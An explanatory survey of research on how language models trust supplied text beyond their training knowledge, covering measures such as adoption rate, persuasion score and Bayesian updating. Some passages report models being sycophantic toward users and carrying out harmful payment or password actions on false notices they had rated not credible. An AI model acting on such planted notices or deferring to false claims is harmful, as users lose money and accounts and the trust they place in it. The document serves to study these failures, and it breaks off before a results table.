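# How language models decide whether to trust supplied information that goes beyond their training knowledge

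## What it means for a language model to trust a text

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this in training, when a developer runs it over an enormous body of writing and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until its predictions are good. A later stage, post-training, uses examples and rewards to turn the text predictor into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Besides what they learned in training, assistants usually draw on search results, uploaded files, emails and the user's own statements, many of which contain claims that the training data can neither confirm nor refute. Researchers have begun to work out which features of a text and its setting determine whether a model builds its answer on such a claim.

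### Parametric knowledge, context and retrieval

Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and can state without any supplied text. It is named for the parameters, or weights, that store it. Context is all the text a model is given when it answers, including documents, search results and the user's words. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes context as a remedy for parametric knowledge that is incomplete or out of date, since correcting the weights requires costly retraining. But models often ignore context that conflicts with what they learned.

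A change of leadership at the American retailer Home Depot shows how the two fit together. According to CBS News' *Home Depot's CEO is stepping down*, Richard McPhail was due to succeed Ted Decker as chief executive on 23 November 2026. Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which events are absent from its training data. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four current Claude models. If a model with that cutoff is asked who runs Home Depot, it can at best name Decker, unless the CBS article is in its context, in which case it can name McPhail.

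A single date makes a model's knowledge cutoff look sharper than it is. Anthropic's reference page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the model's training cutoff separately from its "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The two dates are the same for this model.

By 2024, most commercial assistants already used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), according to *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024). In RAG, a search step takes the user's question, fetches documents that look relevant from the web or a private collection, and places them in the context before the model answers, so the user doesn't have to paste in an article. Sometimes the search step fetches a bad page. *ClashEval* gives the example of Google's AI summaries, which recommended putting glue on pizza, presumably because of an erroneous or satirical website. A model can reject that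 advice using general knowledge, but general knowledge won't help it detect an error in an article that names the wrong finance executive as Home Depot's new chief.

### Three situations

A supplied text can agree with a model's parametric knowledge, contradict it, or go beyond it. An article from 2025 that calls Decker the chief executive agrees with it, and an article claiming that Decker never held the post contradicts it. For a model whose training ended in June, the report of McPhail's appointment goes beyond it. The report doesn't contradict what the model knows, even though the model would otherwise have named Decker, because Decker's tenure up to June is no evidence about November. The model can judge the report only by its general plausibility (a long-serving finance chief is a likely successor) and by whatever the text itself offers.

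A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between the context and the model's parametric knowledge, or between two texts in the context. An uncheckable claim is one about which the model has no specific parametric knowledge. Such claims have several sources, the most obvious being events after the training cutoff. For example, the software developer Simon Willison has published on his blog a notice that Anthropic placed in the standing instructions of its model Claude Opus 5. The notice is about the suspension of two other Anthropic models in June 2026, after Opus 5's training data ended, and Anthropic tells the model that it has no other source on the suspension.

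Private documents, such as a firm's unpublished accounts or a user's correspondence, are normally absent from training data whatever their date. Obscure facts may have been in the training data but left no usable trace. For example, Wu and colleagues' test set includes a question about the year of the census that counted 35 people in 8 families in the Iranian village of Lukhi. Researchers also invent people, places and companies so that no model can have learned about them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) took 373 fictional entities from an earlier data set and altered one attribute at a time, such as a date of birth or headquarters location. This gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible descriptions. They also removed altered values that were proper names with an English Wikipedia article. A model's preference for one version therefore cannot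 come from its memory of the facts.

A model can sometimes check a claim about an event after its training cutoff against what it already knows. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked six models 1,802 questions tied to events after the models' cutoffs. With no text supplied, the models answered between 1.3% and 10.0% of them correctly. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini, whose knowledge ends in June 2024, correctly gave 14 October 2025 as the day Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, a date that a company can announce long in advance. Careful experiments therefore begin with a no-context probe, in which the researcher asks the question without supplied text to learn whether the model already knows the answer. Lai and Huang use the results to sort the questions into known and unknown for each model, but they ask each question only once, so the unknown group may still include a few that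 the model can sometimes answer.

### Why most experiments study contradiction

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* that most earlier research dealt with conflicts between parametric knowledge and supplied text. One reason is that such conflicts are easy to score. The researcher picks a question the model answers correctly unaided, supplies a text with a planted wrong answer, and asks again. If the model now gives the planted answer, the text almost certainly caused the change. Researchers use the term "adoption" for giving the answer that the supplied text supports. When the text agrees with the model's parametric knowledge, the answer is the same whichever the model relied on, so the experiment reveals little.

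Trust is harder to study with claims that a model cannot check against its training knowledge. The model has no correct answer of its own to fall back on, so its main alternative to adopting the claim is to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the answer cannot be determined. But a model may abstain because it doubts this particular text or because it is cautious about everything, and the response looks the same in both cases. Researchers also have to keep writing new questions, because events after the training cutoff of one generation of models fall within the training data of the next.

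Results from contradiction experiments apply only partly to information beyond a model's training knowledge, because a model's resistance to false text in those experiments depends heavily on memory. Lai and Huang gave models short false passages and told them to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed correct where the two disagreed. On questions about events before its training cutoff, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 adopted 33.1% of the false answers when a test without the passage had shown that it knew the right answer, and 76.4% when the test had not shown this. On events after the cutoff, it adopted 92.0%. The groups of questions also differ in topic and difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of memory alone. But the gap is large, and testing GPT-5.1 only on familiar facts would have greatly understated how often it adopts false answers when it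 lacks the relevant knowledge.

The task matters too. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, had models turn short data records into prose. Some records held true local facts from the Czech Republic and Slovakia, some held altered facts, and some were fictional, which roughly reproduces the three situations. The researchers expected more mistakes on the altered records, but faithfulness to the record fell by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. Rewriting a record requires little outside knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) reports more generally that conflicts between a text and a model's knowledge do little harm in such tasks but substantial harm in tasks that depend on knowledge. A finding about how models answer questions may not hold for how they summarise or rewrite.

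### Trust as the weight of a claim

Trust here means how far a supplied claim moves the model's answer towards that claim. Researchers measure this shift from the prior, which is the probability the model gives an answer before it reads the supplied text, and they have several formulas for doing so. This definition covers only the claim's effect on the answer and leaves open whether the model also believes the claim.

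Trusting a document's claims is different from obeying its instructions, and developers want models to treat the two differently. In its published guidelines for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to treat instructions inside documents, search results and tool outputs as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but follow what the user wants. For factual content, Anthropic asks Claude to use judgement, with reasonable trust in a well-established programming tool and scepticism towards unreliable websites. OpenAI's comparable scheme, the Chain of Command, ranks instructions by the authority of whoever gave them. This kind of authority has no bearing on accuracy. For example, a user has far more right than a news website to direct the model, but the website may be much better evidence about who runs Home Depot.

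Sycophancy, an excessive tendency to go along with what the user believes or prefers, is harder to separate from trust, because a user's statement is both evidence and the opinion of the person the model is serving. *BASIL* (2025) proposes to measure it by comparing the model's change of answer with the change that the new information would justify under the rules of probability. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested for it more directly. They took multiple-choice questions that four recent models had answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong option, and varied who made the claim. The models followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, but they followed apparently credible outside sources far more often than either.

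In another condition, the researchers told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's false claim had about the same effect as before. Deference to the user therefore does not seem to depend on the user seeing the answer, and much of it looks like a habit of giving weight to whatever the context contains. The result does not show where this habit came from, and training that rewards agreement could produce a model that agrees even when the user will not see its answer.

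A model's stated opinion of a source is also an unreliable guide to the weight it gives that source. When Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models which of two sources was more credible, the models' answers mostly agreed with their behaviour, but in 38 of 195 comparisons they differed significantly in the opposite direction. The gap can be wider when a model acts. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed five models false notices about payments, passwords and schedules, asked them to rate each notice's credibility on a seven-point scale, and then passed on a user's request to act on the notice with simulated tools. Depending on the model, they carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases where they had rated the notice 3 or lower. Obedience explains part of this, since the models acted less often when the researchers removed the direct request. Chu and Huang (2026)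 note in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* that studies of trust between people similarly distinguish finding someone trustworthy from being willing to depend on them.

### Two ways to go wrong

A model can accept a false claim or reject a true one. Automation researchers have long called these two errors excessive reliance and disuse. Suppose a search system fetches 100 articles about appointments made after a model's cutoff, and 90 of them are correct. If the model always follows the text, it gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Always ignoring the text would keep it from repeating the 10 errors, but it couldn't give the 90 right answers either, because it learned nothing about these appointments in training. On questions where the model did learn an answer, ignoring the text means keeping that answer even when it is outdated or wrong.

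An experiment that supplies only false texts would give the second model a perfect score. Wu and colleagues make this point and test both errors. When only the model's own answer was right, OpenAI's GPT-4o switched to the document's wrong answer in 60.8% of cases. When only the document was right, it kept its own wrong answer in 4.1%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus of the time, the figures were 31.3% and 4.2%. Opus made the first error about half as often as GPT-4o and the second about equally often, which is possible when a model has knowledge to check the text against.

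Models that accept less false information often reject more true information. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 took up the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a source described as reliable made the same suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. The suggestion was correct in half of those questions, so Opus missed many correct suggestions that Sonnet accepted. Warnings can have a similar effect. When Kanaan and colleagues warned Gemini-3.6-Flash about misleading notices, its harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but its correct handling of legitimate notices also fell, from 89% to 48%. This tradeoff is hard to avoid when a model can't check a claim, because doubting the claim doesn't give the model the correct fact. When Lai and Huang told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to verify passages about events after its cutoff, it stopped adopting the false answer in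 247 cases, but it abstained in 243 of them and gave the right answer in only four. Its accuracy on true passages dropped from 71.6% to 56.0%.

A model can accept a false claim without judging badly. Shapira and colleagues argue that the fair standard is the support available when the model answers, since good evidence sometimes points to a falsehood and an unsupported assertion is sometimes true. When Lai and Huang tested GPT-5.1 on material from after its training cutoff, it adopted 92.0% of the false answers and gave the right answer from 86.9% of the true passages, so it hardly distinguished between them. By Shapira and colleagues' standard, this result reflects less badly on the model than it seems to, because Lai and Huang matched the passages in length, wrote them all in the same news style and named no sources, so any reader would have had little besides plausibility to tell them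 apart.

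## How trust in supplied text is measured

To study claims that a model can't check against its training knowledge, researchers can invent them, take them from recent news, or ask the model questions without supplied text and keep only those it fails to answer correctly. With each method, the model may still have learned more about the claims in training than the researcher intended.

### Making claims uncheckable

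The surest way to test a model on facts it hasn't memorised is to invent them. For *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 15 fictional timelines of ten news events each, with articles and questions about them. They checked the name of every person, place and organisation against Wikipedia to avoid well-known real ones. GPT-4o could still have retold a real scandal with the names changed, so at each step it wrote several mutually exclusive summaries of what might happen next, and the procedure picked one at random. Physical laws and common sense still hold in these stories.

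Schuster and colleagues took their fictional entities from this data set. Because the entities are invented, a model can't have learned the specific facts about them unless the data set ends up in its training data, a risk that Glockner and colleagues tried to reduce by encrypting it. One invented job or birth date may still look more likely to a model than another, so Schuster and colleagues also showed models each pair of versions without sources. Depending on the model, the altered value was favored between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, so on average neither version had much of an advantage. Invented entities also differ from the subjects of most real news because a model has no background information about them. A model that reads about Home Depot's new chief executive, by contrast, has already learned a good deal about the company in training.

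Tests can use real events from after a model's training cutoff, but the cutoff date doesn't reliably show what the model doesn't know. Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo weekly news quizzes with no text supplied. OpenAI put the model's cutoff at December 2023, but its accuracy dropped sharply on quizzes from around March 2023, so it didn't know about many events from the months before its cutoff. On news from after the cutoff, it still scored above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because it could rule out some options by common sense.

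A question about recent news can also depend on older facts. One of Lai and Huang's questions belongs to a news entry from April 2026 but asks which office the Virginia politician Justin Fairfax held between 2018 and 2022. Another asks how long the Boko Haram insurgency had lasted by April 2026, which a model can work out if it knows when the insurgency began. Lai and Huang suggest keeping the questions and passages even after newer models have learned about the events, so researchers can run the same test on those models.

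A no-context probe tests the model directly, so it catches cases that a training cutoff date would miss. Whether a fact is known depends on the model as well as the question. Of 1,825 questions about events before the cutoffs, GPT-5.1 answered 1,422 correctly without a passage and DeepSeek-V3 only 749. But the probe is a coarse test of ignorance, because Lai and Huang count a question as unknown if the model either abstains or answers wrongly. A model that answers wrongly may have learned a false or outdated fact, which the passage then contradicts. Restricting the test to questions on which the model abstains, or gives a different answer each time, would better identify cases where the model has no knowledge to check the passage against.

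### Counting answers

The simplest measure is the adoption rate:

adoption rate = answers that match the supplied claim ÷ all questions asked

Lai and Huang sort each response to a false passage into one of four groups: the planted answer, the correct answer, an abstention, or some other error. The adoption rate is the share of questions for which the model gives the planted answer, so 150 out of 200 is 75%, regardless of which groups the other 50 responses fall into. To measure the effect of changing the instructions, they ask the same questions again and report (b − c) ÷ N, where b is the number of questions that move into adoption, c is the number that move out, and N is the total. If 30 of 200 questions move in and 10 move out, adoption rises by 10 percentage points, even though 40 answers changed.

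In *ClashEval*, Wu and colleagues define the errors of rejecting a true text and accepting a false one by comparing the model's final answer, given with a document, with its unaided answer:

prior bias = P(final answer wrong | document right, unaided answer wrong)

context bias = P(final answer wrong | document wrong, unaided answer right)

The vertical bar means "given that". Published values depend on how the cases are counted. The 31.3% for Claude Opus counts only the cases in which the model gave the document's wrong answer. The model gave a different wrong answer in another 10.2%, and the definition covers both, so the total is 41.5%. The paper's text, however, gives Opus a context bias of 15.7%, half of 31.3%, apparently because the denominator also includes the cases where only the document was right. A reader comparing models across papers needs to know which of these figures each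 paper reports.

Context bias can't be measured for claims the model is unable to check, because it requires the model to answer correctly without the supplied text. The same is true of an older measure, the memorisation ratio, which is the share of knowledge conflicts in which the model keeps its own answer. For claims beyond a model's knowledge, the remaining measures are the adoption rate on false texts and the accuracy on true ones, used together.

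### Measuring shifts in probability

Counting answers misses any influence too weak to change the final answer. Before a model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and researchers with access to these probabilities can see smaller movements. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, used them to define a persuasion score for a text:

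persuasion score = Σ P(a | text) × ln [P(a | text) ÷ P(a)]

The sum runs over all possible answers a. P(a | text) is the probability of an answer with the text in the context, and P(a) is its baseline probability. In the formal definition, the baseline is an average over many possible texts. Suppose a yes–no question has a baseline of 0.5 for each answer, and a text raises the probability of "yes" to 0.9. The score is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. A text that doesn't change the probabilities scores 0.

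The susceptibility score belongs to the question, and is the average persuasion score over all the texts that might come before it:

susceptibility score = Σ P(text) × persuasion score of the text

*Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) describes susceptibility as how much the answer distribution differs, on average, before and after the model receives additional context. Suppose a yes-or-no question can come with one of two equally likely texts, one that pushes "yes" to 0.9 and one that pushes "no" to 0.9. Each text scores 0.37, so the question's susceptibility is 0.37. The maximum here is ln 2, about 0.69, reached when the text fully determines the answer.

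These scores require neither a correct answer nor a knowledge conflict, so they suit claims that can't be checked. Du and colleagues tested them on 122 types of fact, with 50 real and 50 invented entities for each, using six models from the small open Pythia family. To save computation, they looked only at the next token, the short piece of text that begins the answer. The scores matched visible behaviour only loosely. In one of the models, texts that the model followed in its answer had significantly higher persuasion scores than other texts for 59% of the fact types when the question was open, and for 34% when it was a yes–no question. One weakness is that the score counts any change in the probabilities, even one away from what the text claims.

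Schuster and colleagues use a plain difference, which keeps the direction. They show a model two conflicting tables, A and B, and read off the probability that it picks A's version, first without sources and then with a source named for each table:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

If naming the sources raises the model's probability for A from 0.55 to 0.72, the source preference is 0.17. The subtraction removes the effect of anything else that favoured A, such as a more plausible birth date. But the 0.17 could reflect trust in A's source, distrust of B's, or both, so the researchers also run comparisons in which one table is labelled only "No source available". The measure also has a ceiling, since naming an excellent source can add at most 0.05 if the model already gave A a probability of 0.95.

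### Comparing rival texts and estimates

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, worked with real web pages on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph that supports "yes" and one that supports "no", told it to use only those texts, and recorded its answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of such contests in which the model gives the answer the paragraph supports:

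win rate = contests won ÷ contests against opposing paragraphs

If a "yes" paragraph is paired with six "no" paragraphs in both orders, and the model answers "yes" in nine of the 12 comparisons, the paragraph's win rate is 75%. Wan and colleagues required each paragraph to be paired with at least five different opposing paragraphs. A model that tends to answer "yes" would inflate the win rate of every "yes" paragraph, so when they looked for features of convincing text, they used equal numbers of convincing and unconvincing paragraphs on each side of a question.

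A win rate also depends on the opposition, since a mediocre paragraph does well against bad ones. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, faced the same problem when they studied which websites models favour in choosing products, hotels and research papers from search results. They paired items from different sites that met the same requirements in the user's request. They then fitted a statistical model that estimates one rating per site from all the comparisons, much as chess ratings allow for the strength of each opponent. From each rating, they calculated how much more often a model would select that site's items than an average site's. This measures selection, which is related to trust in a claim but not the same thing.

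Some questions have a number as their answer, and a model can then settle between its sources. For this case Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, adapted a measure from research on how people take advice. Their models read a workplace chat in which four sources give estimates, and then produced an estimate of their own. The Source Preference Index measures how far that estimate lies from the consensus of the other sources towards one focal source:

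Source Preference Index = (model's estimate − consensus) ÷ (focal value − consensus)

An index of 0 means the model stayed with the consensus, and 1 means it adopted the focal value. In one example, the consensus on a company's customer retention is about 82%, a dissenting analyst says 49% (the focal value), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "around 52-55%". Using the midpoint, 53.5%, gives an index of (53.5 − 82) ÷ (49 − 82), or about 0.86.

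Pradhan and Goley warn against comparing the index across different levels of agreement. Suppose one of the three other sources switches from 82 to the analyst's 49. The consensus, which is the mean of the three, falls to 71, and the index becomes 0.80 even though the model's answer is still 53.5. So they compare different presentations of the analyst's claim only when the other sources stay the same. A model might also drift towards a precise number simply because it is prominent in the text. To test this, Pradhan and Goley asked models which source they would rely on most, without requesting an estimate, and the models' choices were consistent with the index.

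### Stated and revealed trust

Stated trust is what a model answers when asked how credible a source or text is. It is far easier to measure than revealed trust, the weight that the source or text carries in the model's other answers, but the two often differ. Wan and colleagues showed models examples of a one and a five, then had them rate the credibility of single web pages on that scale. The ratings had little correlation with the paragraphs' win rates.

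The researchers conclude that models are largely unable to say how convincing a text is. However, the mismatch between the models' ratings and the win rate may arise partly because the models rated each page without seeing the disputed question. The win rate depends heavily on how relevant a paragraph is to that question, so a highly credible page can still contribute little to the answer.

Schuster and colleagues made a closer comparison by using the same kinds of source in both tests, and they asked the direct questions in 20 wordings and both orders. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the two tests gave opposite preferences. In another 139, direct questions gave significantly stronger preferences in the same direction. In two of the reversals, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B sided with younger people over older ones when resolving conflicts, but rated the older people as more credible when asked.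 The models also agreed with each other more on direct questions, scoring 0.77 rather than 0.59 on a scale where 1 means that all models rank the sources identically.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found a similar pattern in 12 models. They asked the models directly about sources and, separately, had them choose between two articles with the same content but different source labels. Agreement between the source rankings from the two methods varied widely by model and type of source, and the direct questions again produced more extreme preferences. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour news accounts with fewer followers, but it gave more weight to higher follower counts when choosing between articles. Asking a model about its preferences can therefore exaggerate them and sometimes reverse them.

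### Confounds

Many models favour an answer because of its place in the list. To control for this, Schuster and colleagues and Wan and colleagues run every comparison in both orders. Song and colleagues, who use up to ten search results, rotate the list until every item has appeared once in every position. Balancing the order stops position from favouring either side, but a strong position bias can still hide a source preference. For example, a model that always picks the first table will show a source preference of zero, even if it would favour one source without the position bias. In Schuster and colleagues' data, models with a stronger position bias tended to show weaker source preferences, which suggests that the measured preferences are, if anything, too small.

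Forced choice is a more serious problem for uncheckable claims, because the right response is often to abstain. If a model must answer A or B, even a slight preference can decide the answer. Schuster and colleagues repeated their experiment with a third option, "Can't be answered". When no sources were named, the tables gave no basis for choosing between the two versions, yet the average probability of that option ranged from 0.2% for two of the OLMo-2 models to 59.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. The preferences persisted with the third option, and 11 of the 13 models ranked the types of source as before. Forced choice evidently doesn't create these preferences, but it hides the most common response for a model like Qwen2.5-32B. The experiment also didn't let the models reason step by step, which might change the answers.

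The way researchers produce a false text can also distort the results. An early method was to swap one name for another in a real passage. If "Paris" becomes "Oslo" in an article that later mentions the Seine, a model may reject the article because it is incoherent, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model trusts its memory over the text. Longpre and colleagues used this method in 2021 and, according to Wu and colleagues, found that models strongly preferred what they had learned in training. By contrast, Lai and Huang note that Xie and colleagues later found models highly receptive to false evidence when it was coherent.

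More recent experiments avoid crude swaps. In Lai and Huang's set, a model wrote 96.8% of the false passages from scratch as fluent news reports. Schuster and colleagues checked their altered tables by hand and removed absurdities such as a married child.

Another model now usually decides which answer a free-form response gives. Lai and Huang used Gemini-3-Flash both to write the passages and to grade the answers. As a check, GPT-5.1 regraded 200 responses and agreed with Gemini on 92.0% of them, but on only 80% of those Gemini had labelled as other errors. The two agreed on 99.4% of a further 6,314 responses, but Gemini had labelled about 95% of these as adoption, which leaves few difficult cases. GPT-5.1 was also one of the models tested, and no human graded the responses, so errors shared by the two graders would go unnoticed. Song and colleagues removed web addresses and source names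 before a model judged whether an item met the user's requirements, so that the judge could not itself favour a source. They also compared the model's judgements with those of human annotators and found that it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

Even careful grading can fail when a change in instructions also changes the format of the answers. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) compared prompts that differed in how strictly the model had to rely on supplied facts. The prompts produced differently formatted responses, and the scoring method was more sensitive to some formats than to others, so the scores could not isolate the effect of the instructions. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these grading problems, which is one reason Glockner and colleagues chose them. They included "unanswerable" as an option so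 that a model could still abstain.

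## The model's own knowledge and the plausibility of a claim

A model that can't check a claim in a text can still judge how likely the claim would be without that text. Bayes' rule gives a standard for weighing that judgement against the evidence from the text.

### The Bayesian standard

The rule is simplest when written in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

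posterior odds = prior odds × [P(text | claim true) ÷ P(text | claim false)]

The prior odds are the odds the model assigns to the claim before reading the text, and the posterior odds are the odds it assigns afterwards. The factor in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the text would appear if the claim were true divided by the probability if the claim were false.

Suppose a business website names the right person in 90% of its reports on new chief executives, and its mistakes are spread evenly over 20 other people. If the person it names has the job, the chance of this report was 0.9. If someone else has the job, the chance of the website wrongly naming this person was 0.1 ÷ 20, or 0.005. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 ÷ 0.005 = 180.

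Suppose the site now reports that Home Depot's finance chief will take over the company. If a model gave this a prior of 10%, the odds rise from 1/9 to 20, a probability of about 95%. If the site instead names a pop singer, whose prior was 1 in 10,000, the odds rise from 1/9,999 to 0.018, or about 2%. The two reports are equally strong evidence, but a reader should believe the first and doubt the second because their priors differ. A second website that independently names the singer multiplies the odds by 180 again, to 3.24, or about 76%. But if the second site copied the first, it would have named the singer whether or not the report was true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at about 2%.

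Most pairs of reports fall between independence and copying. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that multiplying the likelihood ratios of dependent reports over-counts the evidence. It describes a correction that raises each ratio to a power below 1. With a power of one half, two reports with ratios of 180 have a combined ratio of 180, the same as one uncorrected report.

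The ratio also depends on what kind of mistakes a source makes. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, calculate it by multiplying the odds that the source is right (0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9) by the rarity of the particular error (1 in 20), so 9 × 20 = 180. An editor is more likely to confuse two executives than to mistake an executive for a singer. If only 1 in 10,000 of the site's mistakes named that singer, the ratio would be 90,000, and one report would raise the claim's probability to about 90%. Surprising news can deserve belief partly because the source would rarely make that particular mistake, which a single trust score for the website can't capture.

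### Where a prior comes from

A model's prior can come from specific knowledge or from general plausibility. Specific knowledge is memory of the fact itself. A model that has learned that Ted Decker is Home Depot's chief executive will assign a low probability to the claim that he never held the post. General plausibility is how well a claim fits what usually happens in similar cases. Because boards often promote finance chiefs and don't appoint pop singers, a model can judge a finance chief the more likely choice for chief executive, even at a company it has never read about.

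*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes plausibility as a matter of degree, as a lack of surprise in a given context, and as likelihood in the world rather than in text. The last point is a problem for language models because they learn from text, and writers focus on unusual events. For example, newspapers report far more plane crashes than safe landings.

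When a model can't check a claim against its own knowledge, it can only judge whether the claim is generally plausible, which rules out much less. A model that remembers the year of the census for the Iranian village of Lukhi can reject any other year. Without that memory, it can still reject 1650 or 2053, but it has little reason to prefer one recent census to another. It therefore has almost no basis for rejecting a false claim with ordinary content. This fits Lai and Huang's finding that GPT-5.1 adopted more false answers about events after its training cutoff.

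### How much weight models give their priors

Researchers can test whether a model follows Bayes' rule by asking it for each probability in the rule separately. *BASIL* asks for the probability of an outcome, the probability of the evidence, the probability of the evidence if the outcome does or doesn't occur, and finally the probability of the outcome given the evidence. The last figure should match what the rule yields from the others. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violate the rule when they update on evidence in the context. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families, all without post-training, and found that the larger and more capable ones came closer to the rule.

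Kawada and Kellis measured the direction of the error. They recorded how much probability a model gave to various answers to an arithmetic problem, then showed it one of those answers as the report of a tool or a user, and looked at the probabilities again. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so their equation reads:

final log-odds = w × prior log-odds + effect of the evidence

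A model that follows the rule gives its own prior a weight w of 1. In all nine models that Kawada and Kellis tested this way, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so every model gave its prior too little weight. The weight was lower when the answer came from a tool than when it came from a user.

A low weight causes the largest errors when a claim is improbable. If a model with a weight of 0.4 read the report about the pop singer and correctly judged the strength of the evidence to be 180, it would give the claim a probability of about 82% instead of 2%. For the finance chief, the probability would be about 99% instead of 95%. These figures only illustrate the size of the effect, since the measured weights come from arithmetic and vary with the task.

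The models still somewhat favored answers they were already likely to give. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer in 65.4% of trials, but comparable wrong answers in only 6.4%. A document is therefore especially likely to mislead a model when it repeats an error the model already tends to make.

A separate experiment found a similar excess with facts. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy freely. If Gemma is 75% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, Gemma's confidence should fall to about 56% by Bayes' rule, so it should keep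 its answer.

When Gemma could no longer see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as the rule allows, while agreeing advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. Even advice with a stated accuracy of 50%, which is worthless in a choice between two options, made Gemma switch more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. With 70% accuracy, that threshold was 96%, when under the rule it should have been 70%. Gemma evidently responded to both the stated accuracy and the disagreement itself.

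### Distance from the expected answer

Wu and colleagues measured how a model's resistance to a wrong document changes as the document's answer becomes less plausible. Their 2024 test set has 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They gave six models each question with a document whose answer they had changed by a controlled amount. They multiplied most numbers by ten factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century in either direction. They altered names and places to three degrees, so "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene" (slight), "Bilgorn Grevalle" (significant) or "Blob Lawnface" (comical).

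The models adopted a document's altered answer less often the further it was from the original. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of a psychiatric drug as 20 mg; the reference answer was 30 mg. It adopted the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the figure was 3, 12 or 300 mg. At the same degree of distortion, Claude Opus followed wrong documents 30% less often than GPT-4o.

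Models were also less likely to adopt a document's answer when they were more confident in their own. For the three models whose probabilities were available, adoption was 1 to 4.5 percentage points lower, depending on the subject, for each 10-point rise in the probability of the unaided answer. Both results are in the direction Bayes' rule implies, but they don't show that the models adjusted by the right amount, and the high adoption rates for wrong documents suggest they didn't.

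The results also don't separate a model's specific knowledge from its sense of what is generally plausible. A dose ten times too high is far from both the dose a model remembers and the doses doctors normally prescribe, so either difference could explain why the model rejects it. The news questions, which Wu and colleagues wrote from articles published in March 2024, come closest to claims a model can't check against its own knowledge. The models answered 6% to 11% of them correctly without a document and 91% to 97% with the correct one. On these questions, the models' confidence in their unaided answers had little influence on whether they adopted the document's answer.

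Confidence was also a poor sign of knowledge on the news questions. Llama 3 gave its unaided answers an average probability of 0.61, although only 7% were right. GPT-4o's average was 0.47, well below its overall average of 0.68, so its lower confidence was at least some indication that it was guessing.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, repeated the approach with 13 models, including GPT-5, and about 670,000 trials. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, showed it a claim attributed to a news site, and asked again. The claim was either the true figure or a third, half, double or triple of it. A model that judged claims well would change its answer more when the claim was closer to the truth than its first answer. The correlation between how much a model changed its answer and how much closer the claim was to the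 truth ranged from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. In 21.3% of all trials, a model that was wrong at first moved towards the truth, and in 22.1% it moved away.

Larger and newer models did better, but knowledge still mattered. Across 65 combinations of model and data set, the more accurate a model's first answers were, and so the less it needed outside information, the more its changes went in the right direction. This is to be expected, because a model that has not learned Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984 may be unable to tell from general plausibility alone that a claim has doubled it.

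### Commitment and familiar facts

A single sentence is often enough to override what a model learned in training when nothing else in the context contradicts it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. He sorted the questions into three equal groups by the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page, a rough measure of how often the fact appeared in training. In one condition, he placed a sentence with a wrong answer before the question. In another, the conversation included the model's own earlier answer as its previous reply, and the user then said that a new source disagreed and gave the same wrong sentence.

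Share of questions on which each model adopted the wrong answer:

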